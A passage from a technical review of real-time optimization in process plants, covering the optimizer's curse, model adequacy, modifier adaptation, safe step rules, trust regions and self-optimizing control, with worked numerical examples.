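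If the prior is right, this correction removes the curse completely. The corrected estimate is the average true value given all the data. Those data already determine which option has the highest corrected estimate, so choosing it adds no further bias.

If all estimates are equally accurate and share a prior, shrinking them changes the forecast but keeps their order. If their accuracy differs, shrinking can also change the decision. Suppose the familiar arrangement has an estimated limit of 101 with an error of 1, and the unfamiliar one has an estimated limit of 103 with an error of 4. With the same prior, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the corrected limits are 100.8 and 100.6, so the familiar arrangement now has the higher limit.

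A plant that corrects its estimate of a constraint also needs a margin, because the true limit is as likely to be below the corrected estimate as above it. Without a margin, a plant running at the corrected limit would exceed the true limit half the time. More generally, *Valuing Winners* (2026), on selection bias in randomized experiments, shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's goal, such as estimating the winner's value accurately or keeping the loss small compared with the best option.

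### When the prior is the weak point

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, popularized the Bayesian remedy, but its readers asked where the prior should come from. Ben-Haim raises the same objection. The five feed arrangements show the effect a wrong prior can have.

The true limits are all exactly 100, so a prior with a standard deviation of 2 is too wide. With the weight w at 0.5, the average excess falls from 2.33 to 1.16 tonnes per hour. But the plant still exceeds its limit in 97% of cases, because shrinking toward 100 never moves an estimate from above 100 to below it.

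A prior with the wrong mean can be worse than none. Suppose the engineers base it on years when the heat exchangers were clean and the limit was 104. The best of the five estimates averages 102.33, and the correction raises it to 103.16. A prior that is too narrow discounts real improvements, such as a new catalyst that raises the limit.

Engineers can also estimate the prior from the options themselves, as Gelman does and as Smith and Winkler do, using an approach called hierarchical modeling. If the estimates vary no more than their errors alone would cause, the true values are probably similar and the correction should be strong. This is unreliable with only five options. If all five true limits are equal, the variance of the estimates averages 4, but its standard deviation across sets of estimates is 2.8. The method also cannot detect an error that all the options share.

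Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The engineers set the lowest value they can accept, then choose the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most, measured in units of its own uncertainty, and still meet that minimum. If the limit must be at least 99, the familiar arrangement tolerates an error of (101 − 99)/1 = 2 units and the unfamiliar one (103 − 99)/4 = 1 unit, so the familiar one is safer. If it must be at least 102, only the unfamiliar one has a high enough estimate. The choice depends on the minimum, and someone still has to judge how uncertain each estimate is.

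### Ignoring changes that noise can explain

RTO systems have long used a simpler check called results analysis. Noisy measurements change the fitted parameters at every cycle, so the calculated optimum moves even when the plant has not changed. In *On-line Statistical Results Analysis in Real-Time Operations Optimization*, Miletic and Marlin proposed statistical methods for deciding whether to apply a new result to the plant.

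Cheng and Zafiriou (2002), in *Results Analysis for Iterative Feedback Steady-State Optimization*, simulated a reactor whose optimizer improved the operating point for 22 periods and then kept moving it around the optimum in response to noise. Measured profit fluctuated much more than true profit, so choosing the period with the highest measured profit would have mostly meant choosing noise. Using a statistical test to skip insignificant moves stopped the needless changes.

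The financial gain from ignoring small changes in the calculated optimum can be small. Yip and Marlin (2003), in *Results Analysis in a Constrained Real-Time Optimization (RTO) System*, ran 100 optimization cycles on a simulated Williams-Otto reactor and compared the uncertainty regions of successive optima. Total profit rose from $106,570 to $106,670 with a moderate threshold for ignoring changes. With a stricter threshold it fell to $106,370, because the system was slow to follow a real change in the reaction rate. The limits in this simulation were a maximum feed rate and a maximum temperature. Controllers hold both directly, so noise could move the calculated optimum but could not cause errors in the location of the limits.

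## Model adequacy and why refitting the model can settle at the wrong point

More measurements reduce errors caused by noise, but not errors caused by a model whose equations have the wrong form. With such a model, the two-step approach can settle at a poor operating point even though the model matches the measurements there exactly.

### Refitting a straight line to a curved plant

At cycle k the plant runs at uₖ until it settles. The first step then chooses the parameters θₖ that minimize the weighted squared differences between measured and predicted outputs,

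J(θ) = Σⱼ [yₚⱼ(uₖ) − yⱼ(uₖ, θ)]² / σⱼ²,

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the noise in measurement j. The second step minimizes the model's cost Φ(u, θₖ) subject to G(u, θₖ) ≤ 0, and the plant moves to the solution. J compares outputs at a single operating point, whereas the optimizer needs to know how profit changes when the plant leaves that point.

Without its safety limit, the plant with one decision variable has a yield worth 6u − u² and running costs of u² at feed rate u, so its best profit is 4.5, at u = 1.5. Suppose the engineers know the costs exactly but model the yield as θu, a straight line that leaves out the poorer conversion at high feed. Refitting sets θ to the measured yield divided by u, which is 6 − u. The model's profit, θu − u², peaks at u = θ/2, so the next feed rate is 3 − u/2.

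| Cycle | Feed u | Measured yield | Refitted θ | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 7.44 | 4.25 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 2.125 | 8.23 | 3.875 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 1.938 | 7.87 | 4.06 | 4.12 |
| Limit | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Each cycle halves the distance to u = 2, where the iteration stops. There the model predicts a yield of 8 and a profit of 4, and the plant delivers both. An engineer who compares the predictions with the results finds no error, although the plant earns the same as it did before the first cycle and 0.5 less than it could.

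The model's error is in the slope of yield against feed, which at u = 2 is 2 in the plant and 4 in the model. For any feed between 1.5 and 2, the refitted model predicts that more feed will raise profit, but in the plant it lowers profit. Mandur and Budman (2015) describe the general case in *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch*. Refitting shifts the parameters to compensate for the structural error at the current point, which can distort the predicted gradients and in the worst case reverse their sign. The iteration can then stop where the plant's gradient is not zero.

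### The adequacy conditions

A model is adequate if some parameter values make its optimum coincide with the plant's. Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor (1994), in *Model adequacy requirements for optimizing plant operations*, developed analytical and numerical checks of whether a model-based optimization system can have this property. They called it point-wise adequacy, because it concerns the model's behavior at a single point, the plant's optimum uₚ⋆. For the two-step approach, there must be parameter values θ that satisfy three conditions at uₚ⋆:

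- The model meets the first-order (KKT) conditions, with the same limits active as in the plant.
- The model's cost curves upward in every direction that the active limits leave open, so that the point is a minimum. These are the second-order conditions.
- Parameter estimation returns these same values of θ when the plant runs at uₚ⋆.

The straight-line model meets the first two. With θ = 3, its profit is 3u − u², which peaks at the true optimum, u = 1.5. But the model predicts a yield of 4.5 there, and the plant delivers 6.75. Refitting at u = 1.5 therefore gives θ = 4.5, and the optimizer moves the plant to u = 2.25, where profit is 3.375. The two-step approach moves the plant away from its best operating point even if the engineers start it there.

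The conditions are hard to check on a real plant because they apply at the plant's optimum, which the engineers are still trying to find. Marchetti and colleagues call them "difficult to both achieve and verify".

Bonvin and Srinivasan argue in *On the Use of Models for Dynamic Real-Time Optimization* that a model used for optimization only has to represent the optimality conditions well, and does not have to be accurate everywhere. They contrast this with ordinary control, where feedback offsets the errors of a poor model. Real-time optimization (RTO) also uses measurements, but usually only of outputs, which give no direct information about the plant's gradients. Some methods therefore correct the optimization with measured plant gradients. For the same reason, a good fit to plant data is weak evidence that a model is suitable for optimization. This problem also arises with neural-network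 models.

### The test on the Williams-Otto reactor

Forbes and colleagues tried their checks on two approximations of the reaction sequence in the Williams-Otto reactor. One is the two-reaction model that omits the intermediate C. It has four kinetic parameters, a frequency factor and an activation energy for each reaction. The activation energy sets how strongly the reaction rate depends on temperature. The plant's measurements cannot determine all four parameters, so Marchetti refitted only the two frequency factors and left the activation energies fixed.

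The equations and prices in his thesis are enough to run the adequacy test. The plant's optimum is at a feed of 4.787 kg/s of B and a temperature of 89.7 °C. The table compares the measured composition there with the predictions of two versions of the model. The first uses frequency factors fitted by least squares, with equal weight on all five mass fractions. The second uses the frequency factors that make both profit slopes zero, as the first-order conditions require.

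| At the plant's optimum | Plant | Model, refitted | Model, zero slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraction of A | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.109 |
| Mass fraction of B | 0.390 | 0.392 | 0.417 |
| Mass fraction of E | 0.291 | 0.295 | 0.277 |
| Mass fraction of G (waste) | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.087 |
| Mass fraction of P | 0.109 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| Change in profit per extra °C | 0 | −1.9% | 0 |
| Change in profit per extra kg/s of B | 0 | +7.7% | 0 |

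The refitted model matches every mass fraction to within 0.005, which most engineers would accept. Yet it predicts that a cooler reactor with more B would earn more, so the optimizer leaves the true optimum. This agrees with Marchetti's simulation, in which the two-step approach settled at 84.0 °C. To make the slopes zero, both parameters would have to be at least 30% below their refitted values. The model would then underpredict the waste by a fifth, so parameter estimation would never return those values. The two-reaction model therefore fails the third condition, as the straight line did.

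The fixed activation energies are part of the explanation. Refitting corrects the reaction rates at the current temperature but barely changes their sensitivity to temperature. At the optimum, one extra degree lowers the output of the valuable product P by 0.06% in the plant and by 0.47% in the refitted model.

### Oscillation and broken limits

The two-step approach can also fail by never settling. If the running costs of the one-variable plant fall by half, to 0.5u², the best feed rises to u = 2, with a profit of 6. The straight-line model's optimum is now at u = θ, so a plant running at feed u moves next to 6 − u. A plant that starts at its optimum of 2 moves to 4, where profit is zero, then back to 2, and so on indefinitely. If costs fall further, to 0.4u², the swings grow by a quarter at each iteration.

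The usual remedy for oscillation is a filter, which moves the plant only a fraction of the way to each new solution. With a fraction of one half, the oscillating plant goes straight to u = 3 and stays there. This is still the wrong point, since the profit there is 4.5 out of a possible 6.

An iteration can also break a limit before it settles at a point that respects it. Suppose the plant releases heat equal to u² and the heat must not exceed 1, which is equivalent to the earlier safety limit of u ≤ 1. The engineers model the heat as hu and refit h at each cycle. At u = 0.8 the refit gives h = 0.8, so the model permits a feed of 1.25. Moving straight to that feed would exceed the heat limit by 56%. With a filter of one half, the plant moves only halfway, to u = 1.025, where the heat exceeds the limit by 5%, and then settles at u = 1. In a real plant, even a brief excess may trip a safety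 system or damage equipment.

The plant ends up within the limit only because the refitted model reproduces the measured heat exactly. A model with fewer adjustable parameters than measurements usually cannot reproduce all the measurements. In the Williams-Otto fit, the five predicted fractions add up to 1, while the measured ones add up to 0.985 because the remaining 0.015 is C. The fit spreads the missing C over the other five, so each prediction is slightly too high. If customers required a minimum fraction of P, the model would predict that the product met the minimum when it fell just short, and the plant could settle there permanently.

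Bonvin and Srinivasan (2013) write in *On the role of the necessary conditions of optimality* that if there is structural mismatch or the data contain too little information, whether the scheme converges, and to which point, "becomes anyone's guess".

### Two refineries in Brazil

Evidence from operating plants is scarce. *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto, 2016) covers two commercial RTO packages from different suppliers, each running on a crude oil distillation unit at a Brazilian refinery. Both packages used the two-step approach, which Câmara et al. describe as the most common and possibly the only strategy in commercial steady-state RTO. Most of the reported numbers come from one package, which ran 1000 times in three months on a model of about 100,000 equations.

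The refit converged in only 59.7% of these runs. This figure refers to solving the fitting problem numerically within a cycle, not to the iteration between plant and model. Câmara and colleagues list three possible causes: the model's strong nonlinearity, parameters that were held constant but may have changed, and the limits of the numerical solver.

When the refit did converge, its results were often implausible. Eleven of the adjustable parameters described the distillation profile of the crude oil, meaning how much of the oil boils off in each temperature range. The refinery changed its crude about once a week, yet many of these parameters commonly shifted by as much as 20% between successive estimates about an hour and a half apart. Bounds kept them within physically reasonable ranges but pushed the error into other estimates.

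The packages also did not reliably detect when the plant was steady. If a steady-state model is fitted while the plant is still changing, its parameters are adjusted to account for the change. Over 23 days, Câmara and colleagues compared a standard statistical test for steadiness with the supplier's version, which adds a tolerance set by the user. The standard test almost never classified the signals as steady and the supplier's version almost always did, so in practice the user's tolerance determined what counted as steady.

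They measured success in two ways, both using profits calculated by the RTO model. The first was the gain that the optimizer predicted at each cycle. It was always positive, as it must be when an optimizer converges, but its median was only 0.01%. The second was the profit at the start of each cycle minus the profit predicted by the previous cycle. Its median was negative, so profit typically fell short of the forecast, as expected from the optimizer's curse. Profit below the forecast can still be an improvement, but the study had no period without RTO to show whether it was. The study does show that the predicted gain, which the researchers call the most used measure of RTO performance, is a poor guide to what the plant earns.

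Other reports on industrial use are less detailed. Researchers often cite a 2011 assessment by Darby, Nikolaou and colleagues for observing that RTO is less widely used than its economic promise would suggest. Cutler, Golden and Johnston (2014), in *RTO has not Realized its Potential Due to Conflict with MPC*, attribute the shortfall partly to political and management problems and partly to unresolved technical ones, including the conflict with MPC. Two of the three had ties to a control technology company, which gave them a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

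### When refitting works

Câmara and colleagues accept that the two-step approach fails under structural mismatch but question whether this is the main problem in practice. Noise of unknown form, wrong values for fixed parameters, poor solvers and faulty steady-state detection can also spoil the result, and some of these would harm any method that relies on steady-state data. They also consider it impractical to measure gradients in a large plant because of the number of experiments required.

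If the mismatch is parametric and the data are informative, refitting the model leads to the plant's optimum. Suppose the yield model, θ₁u + θ₂u², has the right form. Measured yields of 5 at u = 1 and 8 at u = 2 give θ₁ = 6 and θ₂ = −1, and the next optimization finds u = 1.5 exactly. Bonvin and Srinivasan confirm that convergence in one iteration is possible under these conditions, but add that real plants rarely meet them.

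The example needed data from two feed rates because a plant that stays at u = 1.5 provides only one equation for two unknowns, however often the engineers repeat the measurement. To estimate both parameters, they have to run the plant at a less profitable feed rate for a while. Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin (2007), in *Real-Time Optimization of Continuous Processes via Constraints Adaptation*, describe this as a conflict between parameter estimation and optimization. Fitting the model to several past operating points at once partly solves the problem, because the data can then determine more parameters.

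Even an inadequate model can be worth refitting when the plant changes. Suppose poorer raw material lowers the yield of the one-variable plant to 5u − u². If the plant stays at u = 2, its profit drops from 4 to 2. The two-step approach with the straight-line model moves it to u = 1.67, where its profit is 2.78. The best possible profit is 3.125, so refitting recovers about two-thirds of the difference between that and the profit at u = 2.

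Slopes also matter less when limits determine the optimum. In the heat example, the straight-line model has the wrong slope for both yield and heat, but the plant still settles at its true optimum of u = 1 because one active limit fixes the only decision variable. Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin found something similar in a simulated reactor with two feeds and limits on total flow and heat release. They used measurements to correct only the predicted heat and left the model's parameters unchanged. The true rate constant of the main reaction ranged from 0.3 to 1.5, while the model kept it at 1.5. The loss from the wrong slopes stayed below 0.6% and was zero wherever both limits were active.

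## Correcting the optimization with measured plant gradients

The two-step approach can settle at the wrong point because it corrects the model's outputs but not its gradients, which describe how those outputs change with the inputs. Engineers can instead measure the gradients on the plant and add the difference between the measured and modeled values to the optimization problem. The optimizer can then reach the plant's optimum even if the model's equations are still wrong. Measuring the gradients requires extra experiments, and the plant may cross a limit before the corrections settle.

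### From ISOPE to modifier adaptation

Roberts proposed the first version in 1979 as Integrated System Optimization and Parameter Estimation (ISOPE). As Marchetti and colleagues describe it, ISOPE keeps both steps of the two-step approach but changes the second. The engineers refit the model until its outputs equal the plant's at the current point uₖ. They also measure how the plant's outputs respond to each decision variable and compute

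λₖᵀ = ∂φ/∂y · [∂yₚ/∂u − ∂y/∂u].

The bracketed term is the model's error in the slope of the outputs, and the factor in front converts that error into money. The optimizer then minimizes Φ(u, θₖ) + λₖᵀu instead of Φ(u, θₖ).

At u = 2, where the two-step approach left the one-variable plant, the slope of the yield is 4 in the straight-line model and 2 in the plant. Yield counts as negative cost, so λ = −(2 − 4) = 2. Adding λu changes the model's cost from u² − 4u to u² − 2u, which has its minimum at u = 1, so the plant moves away from the false optimum.

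Roberts's version allowed limits only on the decision variables themselves. Brdyś and colleagues added limits on outputs, such as purity, but the plant could break these on its way to the solution, so it needed margins. Tatjewski later argued that refitting was unnecessary, because adding the measured output error to the model's prediction makes the two agree equally well. Gao and Engell in 2005, and Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin in 2009, helped give the method its modern form, modifier adaptation. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and corrects the cost and the limits directly, with three kinds of correction computed at uₖ:

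- εᵢ = Gₚᵢ(uₖ) − Gᵢ(uₖ), the error in the value of limit i (a zeroth-order modifier),
- λᵢ = ∇Gₚᵢ(uₖ) − ∇Gᵢ(uₖ), the error in its slope (a first-order modifier),
- λ₀ = ∇Φₚ(uₖ) − ∇Φ(uₖ), the error in the slope of the cost (also first-order).

The next operating point is the solution of

minimize Φ(u) + λ₀ᵀu subject to Gᵢ(u) + εᵢ + λᵢᵀ(u − uₖ) ≤ 0 for every limit i.

The cost needs no zeroth-order modifier, since adding a constant does not move a minimum. For the limits, the zeroth-order modifier matters most. If the vinyl acetate model underestimates the acid in the product by 20 ppm at the current point, ε adds 20 ppm to the prediction, which removes the false margin that the optimizer would otherwise use.

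When the number of active limits equals the number of decision variables, and the model predicts those limits correctly, zeroth-order modifiers are enough. This explains why the simulated reactor with two feeds lost nothing wherever both of its limits were active. In the benzene process, six active limits leave seven of the 13 degrees of freedom, and the best values for those seven depend on the slopes.

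### The theorem and its condition

Marchetti and colleagues state the main result for modifier adaptation: if the scheme converges to a point u∞ that satisfies the KKT conditions of the corrected problem, then u∞ also satisfies the KKT conditions of the plant.

Once the plant is at u∞, the term λᵢᵀ(u − uₖ) is zero there. The corrected limits then have the plant's values, Gᵢ + εᵢ = Gₚᵢ, and slopes, ∇Gᵢ + λᵢ = ∇Gₚᵢ, and the corrected cost has the plant's slope, ∇Φₚ. The KKT conditions depend only on these values and slopes, so they are the same for the corrected problem and the plant problem. The proof holds whatever the cause of the model error.

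This also removes most of the adequacy test that the two-reaction model of the Williams-Otto reactor failed, leaving only the curvature condition. The corrections automatically meet the first-order conditions at the plant's optimum, and there is no parameter estimation to push the model away from it. Marchetti and colleagues report that six variants of modifier adaptation reached the plant's optimum in simulations of that reactor.

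The theorem does not guarantee that the scheme converges, and on the one-variable plant it can fail to. The plant's cost is 2u² − 6u and the straight-line model's is u² − θu, so λ₀ = 2uₖ − 6 + θ. The corrected cost is u² − (6 − 2uₖ)u, and its minimum is at

u = 3 − uₖ.

θ cancels, so any straight line gives the same step. The step leaves only the true optimum, u = 1.5, unchanged. But a plant that starts at u = 1 alternates between 1 and 2 indefinitely, earning 4 each time instead of 4.5.

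A filter stops the oscillation, as it did for the two-step approach. If the plant makes a fraction K of each move, where K is the filter gain, then uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + K(3 − 2uₖ).

| Filter gain K | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.32 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.39 |

Faulwasser and Bonvin proved a more general version for unfiltered steps that never increase the distance between two starting points. If such a step leaves some point unchanged, every gain strictly between 0 and 1 leads to convergence. The step 3 − u meets the distance condition because it keeps all distances the same.

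### Curvature and speed

The step depends on the curvature of the model's cost relative to the plant's. When both costs are quadratic in one variable, with second derivatives H for the model and Hₚ for the plant, each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − K·Hₚ/H. In the one-variable plant, Hₚ is 4 and H is 2, so the factor is −1 without a filter (K = 1).

If running costs fall by half, to 0.5u², the curvatures are 3 and 1 and the factor is −2. A plant that starts at 1.9, near its optimum of 2, then moves to 2.2, 1.6 and 2.8, and its error doubles each time. With a gain of 0.5 the plant still converges to the optimum, but with a gain of 0.7 it does not. The engineers could calculate the range of safe gains only if they knew the plant's curvature.

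The scheme fails in another way when the model has the wrong curvature. In *Enforcing Model Adequacy in Real-Time Optimization via Dedicated Parameter Adaptation*, Ahmad, Singhal and colleagues simulated penicillin batches with a model that omitted the breakdown of penicillin in water. Modifier adaptation moved quickly toward the best final concentration and then oscillated near it, because the model did not satisfy the second-order conditions. The linear corrections could not fix this because they leave the curvature unchanged.

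Their remedy brings back parameter estimation, this time to reduce negative curvature in the model. The refit minimizes the output error plus a penalty on every negative eigenvalue of the model's second-derivative matrix. It found suitable parameter values after one iteration, and the scheme then converged from every starting point they tried. A refit that had no penalty and only accepted or rejected the fitted values afterwards took three iterations and left large oscillations from some starting points. Refitting the two most influential parameters at each iteration achieved 90% of the improvement in three iterations, compared with 58% for a fixed pair. The simulations had no measurement noise, and Ahmad and colleagues left its effect for later work.

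Engineers can also replace the model with one that curves upward everywhere. François and Bonvin (2013), in *Use of Convex Model Approximations for Real-Time Optimization via Modifier Adaptation*, showed that such a convex approximation always meets the adequacy requirement, so engineers don't need to know the plant's optimum in advance to check it. But convexity does not ensure convergence. The straight-line model's cost, u² − θu, is convex, and it still produced the endless oscillation. A more sharply curved model, with a second derivative of 8, would move the plant from 1 to 1.25 and then 1.375, more slowly but without overshoot. The curvature requirement is particularly hard to meet with trained neural networks, which can curve upward in one direction and downward in another.

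Measuring the curvature as well would speed up the optimization but would require many experiments. A full set of second-order corrections for n variables needs (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 operating points, which is 6 for two variables and 21 for five. Marchetti and colleagues consider estimating curvature from a few noisy points an unsolved problem.

### Measuring a slope on a noisy plant

No instrument measures a gradient directly, so it has to be estimated. The simplest method is to change one decision variable by a small amount h, wait for the plant to settle, divide the change in profit by h, and then repeat this for each of the other variables. The simplified vinyl acetate process has five decision variables, so each iteration takes six steady states, one at the new operating point and one after each variable is changed. If the plant needed eight hours to settle, one iteration would last two days,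 and a disturbance in that time would make the comparison unreliable.

The choice of h balances error from curvature, which grows with h, against error from noise, which shrinks with it. In the one-variable plant, the curvature of the profit function puts the measured slope off by 2h. If noise can also change the difference between two profit measurements by up to 0.02, which is half a per cent of a profit of 4, the slope is off by up to another 0.02/h. The scheme settles where the measured slope is zero, so an error of e in the slope shifts the feed by e/4 and lowers profit by e²/8.

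| Perturbation h | Error from curvature | Largest error from noise | Largest loss of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

With a very small perturbation, the loss can reach 0.5, as much as the two-step approach lost because its model was wrong. Marchetti and colleagues' bound for several variables has the same two terms. If the plant already runs close to a limit, perturbing one variable at a time can also push it over.

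Estimating the gradients from the latest operating points avoids the extra runs. However, the points have to spread out in every direction, and they bunch together as the plant approaches its optimum. "Dual" schemes therefore add a constraint that keeps each new point far enough from the line or plane through the previous ones. The plant gives up some profit at that step to get a better gradient estimate at the next. A company with identical units running in parallel, such as fuel-cell stacks, can perturb a different variable in each unit and compare them at the same moment.

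Another option is to measure gradients only in the directions where the model is likely to be wrong. Costello and colleagues did this with a small power-generating kite that flies a repeating path. The path had 40 adjustable inputs, but they estimated gradients in only two directions. The method guarantees only that no move in those two directions would improve the result.

### Staying within the limits before convergence

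The plant satisfies its limits where the scheme converges, but the theorem does not guarantee that it satisfies them before then. In the one-variable plant, the heat release is u², where u is the feed, and must not exceed 1. At u = 0.8, the correction matches the model to the plant's heat release, 0.64, and its slope, 1.6. The corrected model is a straight line that touches the plant's curve at u = 0.8 and lies below it elsewhere, so it permits a feed of 1.025, where the plant's heat release is 5% over the limit.

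In *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes*, Papasavvas (2021) examined a popular real-time optimization technique whose only tuning parameter is a matrix of filter gains, and found a "nonnegligible risk of violating plant constraints".

Bunin, François and Bonvin (2013), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes*, gave a rule that prevents violations whatever algorithm proposes the next point. For each limit j and variable i, the engineers supply a number κⱼᵢ larger than the steepest slope that the limit has anywhere in the permitted range. If u* is the proposed point, the filter gain must satisfy

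K ≤ −Gₚⱼ(uₖ) / Σᵢ κⱼᵢ |uᵢ* − uₖ,ᵢ| for every limit j.

The numerator is the room left before the limit, and the denominator is the most room the full step could use. Suppose the feed can never exceed 1.4, so heat never rises by more than 2.8 per unit of feed, and the engineers choose κ = 3. At u = 0.8 the room left is 0.36, so the plant may move by 0.36/3 = 0.12.

The rule slows the plant because it assumes the steepest slope everywhere. A less cautious method replaces the straight line with a convex curve that lies above the plant's curve. The next table uses u² for the plant's heat release and a curve with twice its curvature for the bound. Each column starts at 0.64, and the limit is 1.

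| Heat release after | Values and slopes corrected | Step limited by steepest slope | Convex upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.051 | 0.846 | 0.966 |
| Step 2 | 1.0006 | 0.943 | 0.9997 |
| Step 3 | 1.0000 | 0.980 | 1.0000 |

The upper bound is almost as fast as the plain correction and remains safe, but it requires engineers to know an upper limit on the plant's curvature, which is the same kind of prior knowledge as κ. Marchetti and colleagues report that κ-based rules often converge too slowly to be practical, and that there is no settled way to choose the step when both safety and speed matter.

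With several variables, the slope rule can also stop the plant near a limit when it could earn more by moving along that limit, because the permitted gain falls toward zero as the plant approaches. In an example from Bunin and colleagues, the algorithm proposes the plant's true optimum at every iteration, but the plant still gets stuck because the straight path to it crosses the forbidden region. Their solution shifts the proposed point so that the plant first moves away from every nearby limit. The plant then slides along the boundary, but the method requires engineers to know the slopes of those limits.

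These guarantees assume a starting point strictly inside every limit, noise-free measurements of the limits, and exact gradients. Bunin and colleagues describe the results as a theoretical basis that engineers cannot apply directly, and they address imperfect knowledge in a second paper.

### Trust regions

A corrected model is accurate only near the point where the engineers corrected it. Farther away, it can still be too optimistic at some points, and the optimizer will favor those points. In the one-variable plant at u = 1, the corrected model predicts that moving to u = 2 will raise profit by 1, but the actual gain is zero.

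Trust-region methods require the next point to lie within a given radius of the current one. After each trial, the method divides the actual gain by the gain the model predicted. If the ratio is too low, the plant returns to the previous point and the radius shrinks. If it is high, the radius may grow. Suppose a one-variable plant with its optimum at u = 1.5 starts at u = 1 with a radius of 1. The trial at u = 2 produces no gain, so the ratio is zero, the plant goes back and the radius halves. The next trial, at u = 1.5, has a predicted gain of 0.75 and an actual gain of 0.5. The ratio is about 0.67, and the plant keeps this point.

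*On the Equivalence Between the Modifier-Adaptation and Trust-Region Frameworks* (Bunin, 2014) showed that, for unconstrained problems, basic modifier adaptation is a trust-region method with two safeguards removed. It searches the whole range instead of a neighborhood of the current point, and it always continues from the latest point instead of the best one, so a single bad step can undo earlier progress. With the safeguards restored, the method converges from any starting point, provided the plant's cost is smooth and the gradients are exact. A later preprint, *A Globally Convergent Composite-Step Trust-Region Framework*, extends this guarantee to constrained problems by splitting each step into a part that moves the plant toward satisfying its constraints and a part that lowers cost.

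The method can reject an operating point only after the plant has run there. A trust region limits how long a bad step lasts, but a trial point can still break a safety limit.

### Gaussian processes in place of measured slopes

del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization*, replaced the linear corrections with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction together with an uncertainty, which grows away from the data. They fitted one to the difference between plant and model for the cost and another for each limit, using every point the plant had visited. The fitted surface smooths out noise and supplies slopes and curvature, so the plant does not need separate perturbation runs. A trust region limits each step.

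Ordinary modifier adaptation was first tested on a problem with two variables, using 30 different sets of random noise. With a filter gain of 0.8, the runs quickly got close to the optimum, but their operating points then scattered widely. With a gain of 0.2, they scattered less but took much longer to get there. The Gaussian-process version scattered less than either, although some runs stopped at a poor point when the optimizer minimized only the predicted cost. Most runs avoided this when the optimizer also favored uncertain points, for example by minimizing the predicted cost minus a multiple of its uncertainty.

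This credit is the opposite of the usual defense against the optimizer's curse, which discounts uncertain estimates. It is acceptable here because the plant measures each chosen point immediately and the trust region keeps the step small. The scheme applied the credit only to the cost and, unlike safe Bayesian optimization, did not add a margin to the limits to allow for uncertainty.

On the Williams-Otto reactor, with limits on the leftover A and the waste product G, every run came close to the plant's optimum within 7 to 11 iterations, though several exceeded a limit on the way. del Rio Chanona and colleagues judge the speed and reliability comparable to those of other modifier-adaptation schemes, so the Gaussian processes had no clear advantage on this reactor.

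Their other test had 12 decision variables, the light and nitrate supplied to a culture of blue-green algae in each of six stages. After 13 initial batches, all eight runs came close to the optimum within another 25 to 40 batches. They consider this fast for 12 variables, but each batch lasts 240 hours, so in a single reactor the search would take 250 to 400 days after the initial batches. Without the physical model, some runs reached the optimum after 20 iterations but others were still far from it after 50, so the model was worth keeping even though its structure was wrong.

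### Applications outside simulation

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the Williams-Otto reactor is the usual benchmark. Of the applications that Marchetti and colleagues listed in 2016, five used physical equipment. Four were laboratory or small-scale set-ups: a flotation column with three inputs, a three-tank system with two inputs, a fuel-cell stack with two or three inputs, and the kite. The fifth was an industrial leaching process with four reactors in series and four inputs. The list compares methods and numbers of inputs but does not include profit gains.

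The optimization of the fuel-cell stack used only zeroth-order modifiers, so it needed no gradients. The stack's electrochemical reaction settles almost instantly, while its temperature drifts slowly. The researchers therefore corrected the limits at an interval between those two time scales and treated the temperature drift as model error. The plant did not have to reach a full steady state between corrections.

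Apart from the kite and a path-following robot, nearly all of the listed studies have fewer than a dozen inputs, and most have fewer than five. Marchetti and colleagues attribute the small numbers to the difficulty of estimating gradients. This supports the objection Câmara and colleagues raised after studying the Brazilian refineries, that a large plant would need too many experiments.

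## Self-optimizing control and feedback in place of a model

Self-optimizing control needs no gradient measurements on the plant, and it can respond to disturbances that arrive too fast for an RTO system. Engineers look for measured variables whose best values barely change from one disturbance to the next, and ordinary controllers hold those variables at constant setpoints. Skogestad calls the arrangement self-optimizing if the loss stays acceptable without reoptimizing after each disturbance. The loss is

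L = J(u, d) − J_opt(d),

where J is the cost of running at u under disturbance d, and J_opt is the lowest cost possible under that disturbance.

In the lecture slides *Self-optimizing control Theory*, Skogestad gives the example of a marathon runner who keeps a constant heart rate. The runner slows down on a hill without calculating a new pace.

### Active constraints first

Engineers usually begin by controlling the active constraints, each of which uses up a degree of freedom. Skogestad's example is a distillation column with a valuable top product and cheap energy. It has two degrees of freedom, and the optimum is at the maximum vapor flow and the minimum top purity, so controlling both constraints leaves nothing to optimize. One controller adjusts the boiling rate to hold the pressure drop over the column at its limit, since the pressure drop indicates how close the column is to flooding.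 Another adjusts the liquid returned to the top to hold the purity at its specification.

This removes the effect of model bias on the position of the limit. A controller with integral action keeps moving its valve as long as the measurement differs from the setpoint, so it can settle only where the two agree, whatever the model predicts. In the one-variable plant, the model that put heat release at 0.8u would have let heat release exceed its limit of 1 by 56%. A controller that raises the feed until the heat meter reads 1 stops at u = 1.

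Feedback also keeps the optimizer's curse from pushing the plant past that limit. In the example of the five feed arrangements, if a controller holds the measured reactor temperature at its maximum, the feed settles at the true limit whichever arrangement the optimizer picks, so the reactor does not overheat. The profit forecast is still too high.

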